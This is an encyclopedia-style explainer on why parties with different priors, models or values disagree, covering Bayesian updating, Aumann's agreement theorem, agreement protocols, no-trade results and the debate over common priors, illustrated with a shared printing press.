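# Disagreement about how the world works: whether parties with different priors can reach agreement, how their differences cause conflict, and how one agent can serve them all

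## What it means to disagree about the world

People who want the same thing and have seen the same evidence can still disagree about what to do, because they hold different beliefs about how the world works. Two doctors who both want a patient to recover may read the same scan and recommend different treatments. Philosophers treat such cases as a problem about rational belief. Economists and political scientists study them as a cause of failed bargains, lawsuits and wars, and computer scientists run into them when one machine has to serve several people. Most of the theory is Bayesian, which means it represents beliefs as probabilities and has one rule for changing them when evidence arrives. In this theory, a party can be any person, state or machine that holds beliefs and may disagree with others.

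### Four sources of dispute

Ada and Ben own a printing press together. Ada wants to run tonight's job on it, and Ben wants to call a mechanic. They could disagree because they have different information, priors, models or values.

Differences in information are the easiest to resolve. Perhaps Ben heard a grinding noise in the morning while Ada was out. Once he tells her, and she believes him, they have the same evidence and the quarrel may be over.

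But suppose both heard the noise, and Ada had always thought the press was reliable while Ben had never trusted it. Then they differ in their priors, the probabilities each held before the evidence arrived. Before the noise, Ada gave a fault a 20% chance and Ben gave it 80%. Priors and information can overlap. If Ben distrusts the press because two earlier presses broke down on him, part of his prior is old information that he could share with Ada. Philosophers and economists still argue over whether any difference would remain if both parties traced back everything they had ever learned.

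A party's model is its set of beliefs about what leads to what. Some of these beliefs connect evidence with hypotheses, such as a belief about how often a faulty press makes a grinding noise. The rest, called the model of the dynamics, are about how actions and events lead to later states and observations. For example, Ada thinks that restarting a jammed press clears the jam, and Ben thinks that it burns out the motor. They could agree that the press has jammed and still disagree about whether to restart it.

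Parties differ in values when they agree on every fact and probability but still rank the outcomes differently. Bonanno (2015), a game theory textbook, uses the example of a British television game in which two contestants each choose "split" or "steal". If both split, each gets $50,000. If only one steals, she gets $100,000 and the other gets nothing. If both steal, neither gets anything. A contestant who cares only about her own money never does worse by stealing than by splitting. One who values fairness and wishes her opponent well does better to split, whatever the opponent does. Both understand the game perfectly, and more evidence about it would not make them agree.

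Economists have long accepted differences in values more readily than differences in priors. In the standard theory of choice, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, each decision maker has her own utilities (numbers for how much she values each outcome) and her own probabilities. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists had accepted personal utilities but in practice rejected personal probabilities.

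Real disagreements combine these sources. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) analyzed what guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast said about the risks of AI. They used several language models to break each argument into premises, and sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. Opposing guests rarely disagreed about current facts. On human extinction, they disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. On jobs, Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agreed that AI will eliminate some. They disagreed on two causal questions, whether the gains will concentrate and whether the displacement will correct itself without policy, and on two questions of value, including whether the transition is worth the loss of stability. Koçak and colleagues expect evidence to help with the causal disagreements and negotiation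 to help with those about values. They also found a kind of disagreement that the printing press example leaves out. Some disputes over AI companions are about what counts as genuine human connection, which is partly a question of what the words mean, and the remedy for that part is to translate between the two sides' meanings. The study covers only the reasons people gave on air, which may not be the ones that moved them.

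### Updating by odds

Bayes' rule is simplest in odds. A party that gives a fault a 20% chance gives soundness 80%, so its odds on a fault are 1 to 4. When evidence arrives, the party multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior is the set of probabilities a party holds after updating. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives the example of a medical test that comes out positive for 95% of people who have a condition and 5% of people who do not. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 95/5, or 19. If 1% of people have the condition, the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the posterior odds are 19 to 99, which is a probability of about 16%. Most people who test positive therefore do not have the condition,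 which is not apparent from the likelihood ratio alone.

An amber lamp comes on at the press. Ada and Ben agree that the lamp lights on 80% of faulty presses and 20% of sound ones, so the likelihood ratio is 4 to 1 in favour of a fault. Ada began with a 20% probability of a fault, or odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by four gives her even odds, or 50%. Ben began at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and moves to 16 to 1, or 94%.

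The gap between their probabilities has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 44. Ben's odds are still sixteen times Ada's, and always will be, because each signal from the lamp multiplies both by the same number. Their probabilities converge only because neither can exceed 100%. After two more lightings, Ada is at 94% and Ben is above 99%. If the press were sound, the lamp would mostly stay dark and both probabilities would fall towards zero. Liang proves the general result that, when the reliability of the signals is known, a party that gives both possibilities some chance at the start becomes practically certain of the true one in the long run. Two such parties therefore end up agreeing, even if their priors differ.

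### One lamp, two readings

Suppose instead that Ada and Ben both start at 50% but disagree about what the lamp means. Ada thinks it is a warning, as before. Ben thinks it lights when the press has passed its self-test, so it comes on for 80% of sound presses and only 20% of faulty ones. When the lamp lights, Ada multiplies her odds of a fault by four and reaches 80%, while Ben divides his by four and reaches 20%.

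If the lamp lights again each time they start the press, and each lighting is independent evidence, their probabilities of a fault develop like this:

| Times the lamp has lit | Ada, prior 20% | Ben, prior 80% | Ada, lamp is a warning | Ben, lamp is a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 94% | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 80% | 98% | 94% | 6% |
| 3 | 94% | 99.6% | 98% | 2% |

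The left-hand pair, who share a model but have different priors, converge as they see the same evidence. The right-hand pair started with the same prior but have different models, so they move apart even though both calculate correctly. The clearest reason that differences in models are harder to resolve is that more shared evidence, which usually reduces disagreement, can increase it.

Ada and Ben also can't find the source of their disagreement by watching the lamp. Ada becomes sure that the press is faulty, Ben becomes sure that it is sound, and each therefore expects the lamp to light 80% of the time. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) makes the general point that two parties can come to predict the same signals forever and still disagree about the state of the world that matters to them, because more than one state could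 produce the same signals.

They also think that most lasting disagreement is of this sort. An economist who doubts that peers influence each other much will read an estimate of strong peer effects as a sign of bad data or methods, while a colleague will read it as confirmation. They are describing their own profession and haven't counted cases, but their view fits what Koçak and colleagues found in the podcast interviews. Speakers there left unstated about a third of their causal premises, which connect what they saw to what they concluded, but fewer than a tenth of their factual ones.

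People commonly read the same evidence in opposite ways because they differ in how far they trust its source. Jaynes (2003), in *Probability Theory*, pointed out that we seldom observe an event ourselves and usually learn only that a colleague, a politician or a reporter has claimed it happened. Scientists mostly trust each other's reports of experiments, so new experiments bring their beliefs closer together. In politics, where everyone suspects the source, the same broadcast can push the beliefs of two sound reasoners further apart. Jaynes's explanation needs qualifying, because distrust alone should only make a listener ignore a claim. If she thinks the source would make the claim whether or not it were true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and her belief doesn't change. For the claim to lower her belief, she must think the source is more likely to make it when it is false.

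A sensible party allows that its own model may be wrong. Liang shows what happens when a party does not. Suppose the lamp lights a thousand times out of a thousand. Neither "80% of the time" nor "20% of the time" fits that record, but if Ada is certain that one of them is right, she becomes ever surer of a fault and keeps predicting that the lamp will stay dark one time in five. Acemoglu and colleagues give a case in which almost anyone would doubt their model. Radioactive residue at three sites in a country would look like proof of a secret weapons programme, but residue everywhere in the country would make inspectors suspect their instruments. Such doubt is reasonable, but it does not by itself restore agreement, because two parties can doubt their models in different ways.

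Ada and Ben would benefit from an observation about which their models make different predictions. *Why Conclusions Diverge from the Same Observations* (Takahashi, 2026), a short conceptual paper, expresses this requirement as a formula that calls for an observation or intervention for which the two models' probabilities differ by more than a chosen margin. For the press, they can easily meet it by watching the lamp on a machine that both know to be broken. Ada gives the lamp an 80% chance of lighting and Ben gives it 20%, so a few trials will show whose model is wrong. The test works because they already agree on what a broken machine is. Parties who have no such agreed case, or whose deciding observation is decades away, can know what kind of evidence they need and still not have it.

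The separation between priors and models is partly a matter of notation. A single, larger prior can cover both the state of the press and the meaning of the lamp, and Ada and Ben then have different priors over the pair. Theorists often use this larger prior, so it is usually what they mean when they assume that parties share a prior. That assumption rules out disagreement about the lamp as well as the press.

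### Three questions

Two conditions matter to whether the parties can be brought to agree: a common prior and common knowledge. Parties have a common prior when they all share the same prior, so that only different information can make their estimates differ. Card players who have watched a fair shuffle share a prior over the hands, and their estimates differ only once each looks at her own cards. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who have each heard privately that the instructor will be late. All of them know it, but each may think she is the only one who does. When one student says it aloud to the others, it becomes common knowledge.

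An example of Liang's, recast here as the throw of a die, shows what the endless "and so on" requires. Ada learns only whether the number is in 1–3, is 4 or 5, or is 6. Ben learns only whether it is 1 or 2, is 3 or 4, is 5, or is 6. Both know this arrangement. The die shows 4. Ada knows that the number is at least 3, since she has "4 or 5", and Ben knows it too, since he has "3 or 4". But Ben can't rule out a 3, in which case Ada would have "1–3" and would not know, so he does not know that Ada knows. If the die had shown 5, each would have known that the other knew, but Ada would not have known that Ben knew that she knew. It would be common knowledge that the number is at least 3 only if the die showed 6. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that parties with a common prior must hold the same posterior for an event once their posteriors are common knowledge. Much of the later work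 is about how far agreement survives when one of those conditions fails.

A difference in belief often causes no dispute. Ada and Ben can hold different opinions about a stranger's press for years without harm, and a difference over a press they own together may even help them, because if Ada thinks it is worth more than Ben does, she can buy his half at a price that pleases both. Disputes start when they must act jointly or divide something whose value depends on the point they disagree about, as when two litigants each expect to win and neither sees a reason to settle.

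A principal is a party on whose behalf someone acts, and an agent is the person, firm or machine that acts. Economists also use "agent" for any holder of beliefs, so "party" is the safer word for that. If Ada and Ben hire a mechanic, they are the principals and the mechanic is their agent. The mechanic's policy, or plan for what to do in each situation, should at least be Pareto-optimal. This means that no change to it would raise one principal's expected utility without lowering the other's, with each judged by that principal's own beliefs. A plan to strip down the whole press is not Pareto-optimal if both owners would prefer a quick test.

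The phrase about each principal's own beliefs matters because people who disagree can both expect to gain from an arrangement that saves no money overall. Suppose that the mechanic will charge $100 whether or not there is a fault, that the owners plan to split the bill equally, and that they care only about what they expect to pay. Ada still puts the chance of a fault at 20% and Ben at 80%. Both would prefer that Ada pay the whole bill if there is a fault and Ben pay it if there is none. Each would then expect to pay $20 instead of $50, even though the bill is still $100.

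## Proofs that parties with a shared prior must agree

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann proved in four pages that parties with a common prior cannot have common knowledge of different posteriors. He was a little apologetic about publishing it, because the mathematics is trivial once the definitions are in place.

### Information as a partition

Ada and Ben's press has stopped because one of its four parts has failed. Their shared prior gives each part the same chance of having failed. The warranty covers parts 1 and 4, and they want to know how likely the repair is to be free. Ada has seen where the oil leaked, so she knows whether the failed part is in the front of the press (1 or 2) or the back (3 or 4). Ben has tested part 4, so he knows only whether that part failed.

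In Aumann's terms, each possible culprit is a state of the world. A party's information partition divides the states into cells, and the party learns only which cell contains the true state. Ada's partition is {1,2}, {3,4} and Ben's is {1,2,3}, {4}. Each knows the other's partition, so Ben knows what kind of inspection Ada made but not what she found. Aumann argued that this assumption does not limit the model, because a state's description can include who learned what. If Ben is unsure whether Ada looked at the oil, each state splits into one in which she looked and one in which she did not.

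Suppose part 1 has failed. Ada considers parts 1 and 2 possible, and the warranty covers one of them, so her posterior probability of a free repair is 1/2. Ben considers parts 1, 2 and 3 possible, so his is 1/3.

They also know each other's numbers before anyone speaks. Ada's number would be 1/2 whatever she had found, so Ben knows it. Ada knows that part 1 or part 2 failed, and both lie in Ben's larger cell, so she knows his number. They still disagree, and Aumann used an example of this form to show that knowing each other's posteriors is not enough to guarantee agreement. Ben thinks part 3 may have failed. In that case Ada would have found {3,4} and could not have told whether Ben's number was 1/3 or 1. So Ben does not know that Ada knows his number, and the numbers are not common knowledge.

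Partitions can also be used to find what is common knowledge. The procedure starts with the true state and adds every state that Ada cannot distinguish from it, then every state that Ben cannot distinguish from any of those, and keeps alternating until there are no new states to add. The result, called the public set here, is the smallest set that contains the true state and does not split any of either party's cells. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds in every state in the public set. In the press example, starting from state 1, Ada cannot distinguish 1 from 2, Ben cannot distinguish 2 from 3, and Ada cannot distinguish 3 from 4, so the public set contains all four states. Ben's posterior is not the same in all of them, so it is not common knowledge.

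### The proof

Suppose it is common knowledge that Ada gives an event A the probability q₁ and Ben gives it q₂. Let P be the public set and p the shared prior.

Ada's cells do not cross the boundary of P, so P is made up of whole cells of hers. Her posterior is common knowledge, so it must be q₁ in every one of those cells. By the definition of a posterior, each cell C then satisfies

p(A and C) = q₁ × p(C)

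Adding these equations over all her cells in P gives p(A and P) = q₁ × p(P). The same steps with Ben's cells give p(A and P) = q₂ × p(P). The left-hand sides are the same number, so q₁ = q₂.

For example, suppose P contains twelve equally likely states. Ada's information divides them into three cells of four, and she assigns A a probability of 1/4 in each. Each cell therefore contains one state in which A happens, so P contains three. Ben's information divides the same twelve states into a cell of four and a cell of eight, and he assigns A the same probability, q, in both. His cells contain the same three states in which A happens, so 4q + 8q = 3, and q is also 1/4.

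The proof uses the common prior when it treats the two left-hand sides as one number. It uses common knowledge when it assumes that each party's posterior is the same in every cell. With the press, Ben would say 1/3 in one cell and 1 in the other, so no single q₂ fits both of his equations. The average of his two numbers, weighted by the probabilities of the cells, is 1/2, which is Ada's number.

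### What an announcement reveals

Ada and Ben can make their probabilities common knowledge by announcing them in turn, without giving reasons, if each trusts the other to be honest and to calculate correctly.

| Announcement | What it rules out | Parts still possible for an outside listener |
|---|---|---|
| Ada: 1/2 | Nothing, since she would say 1/2 in either of her cells | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Ben: 1/3 | Part 4, since he would then have said 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
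| Ada: 1/2 | Part 3, since she would then have found {3,4}, heard Ben rule out 4, and said 0 | 1, 2 |
| Ben: 1/2 | Nothing more | 1, 2 |

Ada says 1/2 twice, and Ben learns something only the second time. He works out what she must have seen to say it, so he moves all the way to her number instead of splitting the difference.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that this process always ends in a common posterior if the two partitions are finite. Scott Aaronson explains why in his talk *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2015). As long as the parties' opinions differ, one party's announcement must eventually split one of the other's cells. Ideal reasoners forget nothing, so split cells never rejoin, and a finite set of states can be split only finitely many times. According to Liang, the process takes fewer steps than the total number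 of cells in the two partitions.

For any number n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis can construct a case in which the parties repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 rounds and agree in the next. Liang works through a small case with nine equally likely states, where the parties estimate the probability that the state is 3 or 4. The first party knows only which of the sets {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9} contains the true state, and the second knows only which of {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9} does. The true state is 1. In each of the first two rounds, the first party announces 1/3 and the second announces 1/2. If the first party's set had been {4,5,6}, the second's first announcement would have told him that the state was 4, and he would have announced a probability of 1 in the second round. Because he repeated 1/3, the second party can rule out 4, and she lowers her probability to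 1/3, which matches his.

Aumann's example was a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start. Each party tosses it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and says 1/3. From these numbers, each can infer the other's toss, and both move to 1/2. The inference is harder if neither knows how many times the other tossed. Three heads and a tail also give 2/3, so neither can tell from the number alone how much evidence the other has. They then need several rounds of exchanging estimates, and each has to reason about how many tosses the other probably made.

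Unlike haggling, announcements can also change the beliefs of parties who already agree. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong gives the example of a coin that lands on one side 90% of the time, though nobody knows which side. Someone flips it twice. Each party sees one of the two flips, chosen at random, and doesn't know which flip the other saw. Both see heads, so both are 90% sure that the coin favours heads. When one says so, the other becomes 94% sure, because there is an even chance that they saw different flips and have two pieces of evidence between them.

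After Ada announces a number, a listener who shares the prior and knows only what Ada has announced should expect Ben's next number to equal hers on average. The same is not always true of Ada, who may know more than her number reveals. After her first announcement about the press, she knows for certain that Ben will say 1/3, while the listener expects his reply to average 1/2. Aaronson therefore claims too much in his example of a forecast about quantum computers, in which Bob says 5% and Alice replies 90%. He concludes that Alice herself should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. Even when limited to the listener, the property is very unlike ordinary argument, in which any onlooker can predict that a liberal's next opinion will remain to the left of a conservative's.

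This property holds on average, so a single transcript can't disprove it. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) proved that any finite conversation, however crazy it sounds, is rational in some context.

### How many messages agreement takes

Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two parties who share a prior can reach approximate agreement in few messages. He had suspected that agreement might take too long to be practical, which would have explained why honest, rational people still disagree. In his setup, the parties take turns announcing their estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as the probability of an event. Within at most 1/(δε²) messages, they reach a point where their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. To agree within 25 percentage points with probability 75%, they need at most 64 messages. This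 bound does not depend on the number of possible states of the world, so it is the same for two experts with decades of separate learning as for two people who have each seen one card.

The proof follows one quantity, the mean square of the latest estimate, averaged over all states with the shared prior as weights. Suppose Ada announces a and Ben then forms the estimate b. Over all the states in which she would have announced a, his estimates average a. It follows that

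average of b² = average of a² + average of (b − a)²

If the two estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the last term is at least δε², so every message that leaves such a disagreement raises the mean square by at least that much. Estimates never exceed 1, so the mean square can't either, and at most 1/(δε²) messages can leave such a disagreement. In the press example, the mean square is 1/4 after Ada's first estimate, 1/3 after Ben's reply and 3/8 after her second. It then stops rising, because Ben's estimate now matches hers in every state.

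Instead of sending an exact number, each party can say only whether its estimate is "high", "low" or "medium" compared with that of an imaginary listener who has heard everything said so far. The number of messages stays of the same order, though with a much larger constant. Aaronson also extended the result to groups. He found cases in which exchanging exact estimates takes nearly 1/ε² messages, because each message settles one disagreement and creates another. In those cases, a different procedure that deliberately blurs some of the information needs only two messages.

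Aaronson calculates the probability of agreement from the shared prior, so his bound means that both parties should expect to agree when they start talking. If their prior is badly wrong about the world, the true state may be one in which they don't agree. Any agreement may also be temporary, since a later message can move their estimates apart again.

Calculation is a more serious obstacle. Aaronson showed that parties with limited computing power could imitate the ideal conversation, and that the time they need does not grow with the amount they know. But it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is above 260,000 even for the undemanding target of agreeing to within 25 points with 75% probability. He called the procedure impractical and hoped for a better one, but still concluded that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement and that attention should return to where different priors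 come from. His proof supports the claim about complexity well for the number of messages, but much less well for the computation each message requires.

### Bets and trades

When two parties' probabilities differ, they can usually find a bet that both expect to gain from. Before they talk, Ada puts the chance of a free repair at 1/2 and Ben puts it at 1/3. Suppose Ben agrees to pay Ada $3 if the warranty covers the repair, and she agrees to pay him $2 if it doesn't. Ada expects to gain 50 cents and Ben about 33 cents.

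But accepting a bet is also an announcement. Ada learns from Ben's acceptance that part 4 is sound, since otherwise he would be sure to lose. If she had found {3,4}, she would now know that part 3 had failed and would back out. She accepts again, so Ben can rule out part 3. His probability rises to 1/2, he now expects to lose 50 cents, and he withdraws. *Agreeing to agree* (Lehrer and Samet, 2011) describes the general process. Each party learns from the other's willingness to bet, until their posteriors are common knowledge, and therefore equal, and no bet is left that both would accept.

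Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved a similar result for markets. In their model, risk-averse traders start from an allocation that is Pareto-optimal by their prior beliefs, and then each receives private information. The traders will never agree to further trade, even though the information has changed what each thinks the goods are worth.

Suppose that after the news arrives, it becomes common knowledge that everyone wants a certain trade. The traders could have signed a contract in advance to make that trade whenever this situation arose. That contract would have raised everyone's expected utility, which contradicts the assumption that their starting position was Pareto-optimal.

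The theorem covers only trade that rests on private information. People still trade because they need cash, want insurance or have more use for the goods. Ada could buy Ben's half of the press because she has more work for it. If her only reason is a private hint that the press is worth more than he thinks, Ben can infer this from her offer.

A converse also holds. On a finite set of states, the parties have a common prior exactly when no bet gives every party a positive expected gain in every state. Such a bet would make it common knowledge that everyone expects to profit. Lehrer and Samet credit this result to 1990s work by Morris, by Feinberg, by Bonanno and Nehring, and by Samet. The test has to include bets whose payments vary from state to state, because checking one event at a time is not enough.

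For two parties the proof is geometric. A prior that could have produced Ada's posteriors must be a weighted average of them, with one weight for each of her cells. These priors form a convex set, meaning one without dents or holes. Ben's possible priors form another. If the two sets share a point, that point is a common prior. If they don't, a flat surface separates them, and its equation gives a payment for each state. With these payments, Ada expects to gain in each of her cells, and Ben, who takes the other side of the bet, expects to gain in each of his.

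We can therefore test for a common prior without reconstructing what the parties believed before they learned anything. Ada and Ben's agreement about the mechanic's bill, in which each expected to pay $20 of the $100, is a bet of this kind. If both still expect to gain after all their beliefs are common knowledge, they do not have a common prior. Whether reasonable people ought to have one is a separate question.

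### Weaker forms of common knowledge

Real parties never have infinitely many levels of knowledge about each other, and a large finite number of levels does not work as an approximation. In the cases with n − 1 repeated rounds, the parties know each other's numbers through many levels of "she knows that he knows" and still disagree as much as they did at the start.

Liang retells a puzzle that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1989, which makes the same point about action. Suppose Ada learns that a joint venture with Ben would pay. Her computer emails his, his confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on, but each message has a small chance of getting lost. A party who goes ahead alone loses more than the venture would have earned. If Ada always holds back when the venture would not pay, then in equilibrium both hold back even when it would, however many messages get through.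 When the messages stop, Ada thinks it slightly more likely that her last email was lost than that Ben's reply was. If Ben missed that email, he would hold back by the same reasoning applied one step earlier, so Ada holds back too.

Keeping all the levels and weakening each one works better. A party p-believes something if she gives it a probability of at least p. It is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone does, and so on. Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, set out the agreement theorem that Monderer and Samet proved for this case and Neeman later sharpened. If parties with a common prior have common p-belief of their posteriors, those posteriors differ by at most 1 − p. With p at 95%, they can be no more than five percentage points apart. Setting p to 1 gives Aumann's theorem. Pacuit and Yang also prove versions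 of the theorem for beliefs that are not probabilities, including rankings of how surprising each possibility would be.

*Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) separates two ways in which parties can fall short of common knowledge. First, each party can almost recognise a certain situation when it occurs, with an error of at most a fraction δ of the situation's probability. Second, the parties' posteriors in that situation are as described except in a fraction ε of cases. (These are not Aaronson's δ and ε.) For small errors, the posteriors then differ by at most (2δ + ε)/(1 + δ), which is just under six percentage points if both errors are 2%.

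Their theorems also cover quantities that vary continuously, such as a temperature. The probability that a posterior is exactly 0.3 is then usually zero, so they work with ranges. If it is common knowledge that Ada's posterior lies in one range and Ben's in another, the ranges must overlap. Their results also extend to parties who communicate over a noisy channel.

One of their guarantees requires only that each party can predict the other's estimate well, but it is much looser. If each can guess the other's probability with a typical error of one percentage point, the theorem guarantees only that the two probabilities typically differ by no more than ten points. So small failures of common knowledge cannot produce large disagreements between parties with a common prior, but the theorem does not rule out moderate ones.

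### Agreement without accuracy

None of these theorems guarantees that the parties agree on a good estimate. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives an example. Alice and Bob each see the result of a private fair coin toss, and the question is whether the two results differ. Alice estimates the probability that they differ at 1/2 whatever she saw, and so does Bob. They agree from the start, and their agreement is common knowledge, so announcing their estimates again changes nothing. If they told each other what they saw, both would know the answer.

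Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis had already noticed that parties can agree on a different probability from the one they would reach by pooling their evidence. They also proved that such cases are rare, because with a randomly chosen prior, the parties reach the pooled answer in one step with probability 1. The LessWrong review shows why with an example in which each party sees one of two dice and estimates the chance that they match. With fair dice, each party says 1/6 whatever she rolled. If the faces instead have slightly different chances, from 16.4% to 17.0%, each roll leads to a different announcement, which reveals the roll. But this works only if the parties announce exact numbers. If they round to the nearest five points, they say 15% whatever they rolled, so people may often fail to reach the pooled answer even though such failures are rare in the mathematics.

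Frongillo and colleagues give a condition under which agreement does imply accuracy, meaning closeness to what the parties would believe if they pooled all their information. That pooled belief could still be wrong about the world. The condition is that the two parties' signals are substitutes, so each signal is worth less to someone who already has the other. Readings from two thermometers in the same room are roughly like this. The coin tosses are the opposite, because Alice's toss alone doesn't reduce the expected squared error, but it removes the entire error of 1/4 for someone who already knows Bob's. The condition must hold at the start and within every smaller set of possibilities that a conversation could single out.

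Under this condition, any conversation that leads to agreement also leads to accuracy, even if the parties have shared very little of what they know. If a quarter of the mean squared gap between their estimates is at most ε, each estimate has a mean squared error of at most 10 × ε^(1/3). This guarantee is weak because of the cube root. To be sure of a typical error of no more than ten percentage points, the parties would have to agree to within about six thousandths of a percentage point. The condition also ensures that parties who are close to agreement stay fairly close for the rest of the conversation.

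Whether two parties agree depends on how the distance between their estimates is measured. If Alice gives a catastrophe a chance of one in ten billion and Bob gives it 1%, the squared difference is tiny, but Alice would ignore the risk and Bob might spend a fortune on preventing it. Frongillo and colleagues therefore extended both Aaronson's result and their own to other measures of distance, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence from information theory, under which these two estimates are far apart.

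## Arguments over whether reasonable parties must share a prior

The agreement theorems apply only to parties with a common prior, so their relevance to real disputes depends on whether reasonable people would have one. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would. He held that fully rational people with the same information assign the same probabilities, so any difference in belief comes from different information or from a mistake. Economists call this view the Harsanyi doctrine.

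### Tracing differences to information

Harsanyi's reasons were partly practical. Players in a game often don't know each other's costs or aims. If they share a prior, a theorist can model the game as one in which chance assigns each player private information, with probabilities that all the players know. But Harsanyi also meant the doctrine as a claim about rationality. According to Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, Harsanyi thought that criteria such as simplicity and indifference (equal probabilities for possibilities that nothing distinguishes) could identify the rational prior for a situation. Hédoin objects that such criteria suit lotteries better than social events. Whether a bank survives, for example, depends on what its depositors expect, so a depositor who knows the criteria for a rational forecast should rely on them only if she thinks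 the other depositors use them too.

Aumann defended the assumption of a common prior in *Correlated Equilibrium as an expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987). He argued that tastes are personal in a way that probabilities are not. We criticise people for wishful thinking, and we consult experts about probabilities but not about tastes. He saw no rational basis for people who have always received exactly the same information to assign different probabilities. He also warned that theories without a common prior give much vaguer results. In one of his examples, one player wins whatever the other loses, yet both expect to win 3 on average, because each thinks they have a 2/3 chance of winning 9 and a 1/3 chance of losing 9.

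Aumann counted upbringing and genetic makeup as information, which makes the doctrine easier to defend but weaker. If Ben inherited a gloomy temperament, that is evidence about the press only if gloomy people are more likely to own faulty presses. Otherwise his genes have changed his opinion without giving him any evidence.

Aaronson asked what could have made two people's priors differ. If the answer is their kindergarten teachers, they had the same prior before kindergarten, and their current beliefs are posteriors from different experiences. The same reply works for every earlier influence until only their genes are left. Each should then wonder how far to trust an opinion that different genes would have reversed. For all they know, someone accidentally switched their priors at birth. This reasoning assumes that every influence acted as evidence. A teacher who frightens a child about machines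 can change the child's probabilities without teaching her any facts about them, and her new belief is not a posterior from her old prior.

Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, add that human DNA has far too few bits to encode a separate opinion on every topic people can argue about. They also point out that most of us expect a person's earlier and later selves to share a prior. If that is because one self causes the next, and conception is the same kind of cause, then parents and children should also share a prior, and so should all descendants of a common ancestor. Most people reject that conclusion, so they need another reason to think one person should keep a single prior.

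### Objections from Morris and Gul

Morris used Aumann's theorem to argue against the doctrine. Apparently rational people publicly disagree all the time, so an assumption that rules this out will miss important features of the world.

Some economists reply that they could explain anything if they were free to give people different priors. Hédoin answers that they already let people's preferences differ, which is no less arbitrary. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* follows Morris in arguing that models without a common prior still rule some things out.

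Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, finds a gap in Morris's argument. Besides a common prior, Aumann's proof assumes, for example, that the parties have common knowledge of what that prior is and of how each of them updates. Suppose Ada announces 50% and Ben isn't sure which prior she started from. He can't work out what evidence she saw, so he may not change his own estimate, even if their priors are the same. The idea that the same evidence supports the same belief gives no reason to think that everyone knows what the shared prior is. Public disagreement is therefore weaker evidence against a common prior than Morris suggested.

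The economist Faruk Gul raised a more basic objection in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, published in 1998. He asked what the prior is supposed to be. If it describes what people believed at some real earlier time, then assuming a common prior means assuming that they all believed the same things and knew that they did. That is a strong factual claim, and Bayesian theory gives no support for it.

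Alternatively, the model could start from what people believe now about the world, about each other's beliefs, and so on. Theorists can often represent these beliefs as if they came from updating a prior over many possible worlds. But most of those worlds only describe what one person thinks another might believe, and Lipman (2003) calls them "fictitious constructs". The model doesn't require that Ada and Ben ever held the prior and knew nothing else. Gul concluded that this makes the prior stage meaningless. If Ada never held the prior, she can't be criticized for abandoning it.

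According to Hédoin, Aumann replied in 1998 that the prior stage can be hypothetical, since axioms often concern situations that never existed. Aumann also proved that people must have a common prior if they update by Bayes' rule and always hold the same probabilities when they have the same information. Hédoin rightly calls this defence circular, because the condition about information is the Harsanyi doctrine itself. Aumann's point about hypothetical situations is better, since a judge can sensibly ask jurors what they would think if they had not read the newspapers. But a juror can remember or imagine that state of mind, and it is much harder to imagine having no information at all.

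Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, do not rely on the prior stage. They start from an example of Gul's, retold here with Ada and Ben. Ada knows whether it is raining, but Ben does not. Ben's probability of rain is either 40% or 50%, and Ada thinks the two are equally likely whether or not it is raining. All of this is common knowledge. No common prior could produce these beliefs. Because Ada's odds are the same in either weather, a common prior would have to treat Ben's number as independent of the weather. Ben's probability of rain would then have to be the same in both cases, but it is 40% in one and 50% in the other.

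Aumann's theorem doesn't detect the conflict, because neither party's probability of rain is common knowledge. A ticket with these payments does reveal it:

| Weather | Ben's probability of rain is 40% | Ben's probability of rain is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0 cents | 22 cents |
| No rain | 20 cents | 2 cents |

Ada values the ticket at 11 cents in either weather, and Ben values it at 12 cents whichever number he has. Both valuations are common knowledge, so she could sell it to him for 11.5 cents and both would expect to gain. The test described earlier for a common prior between two parties is that no such bet exists, and Bonanno and Nehring take this to be what the common prior assumption means.

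So the common-prior assumption does restrict people's present beliefs, which answers Gul's charge that it is meaningless. This doesn't show that Ada and Ben are unreasonable if they violate it. A violation can also be hard to detect. Lipman showed that, in finite models, a common prior places almost no restriction on any finite number of levels of belief about belief. The only restrictions come from the parties' agreement about which states are possible.

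### Hanson's argument from origins

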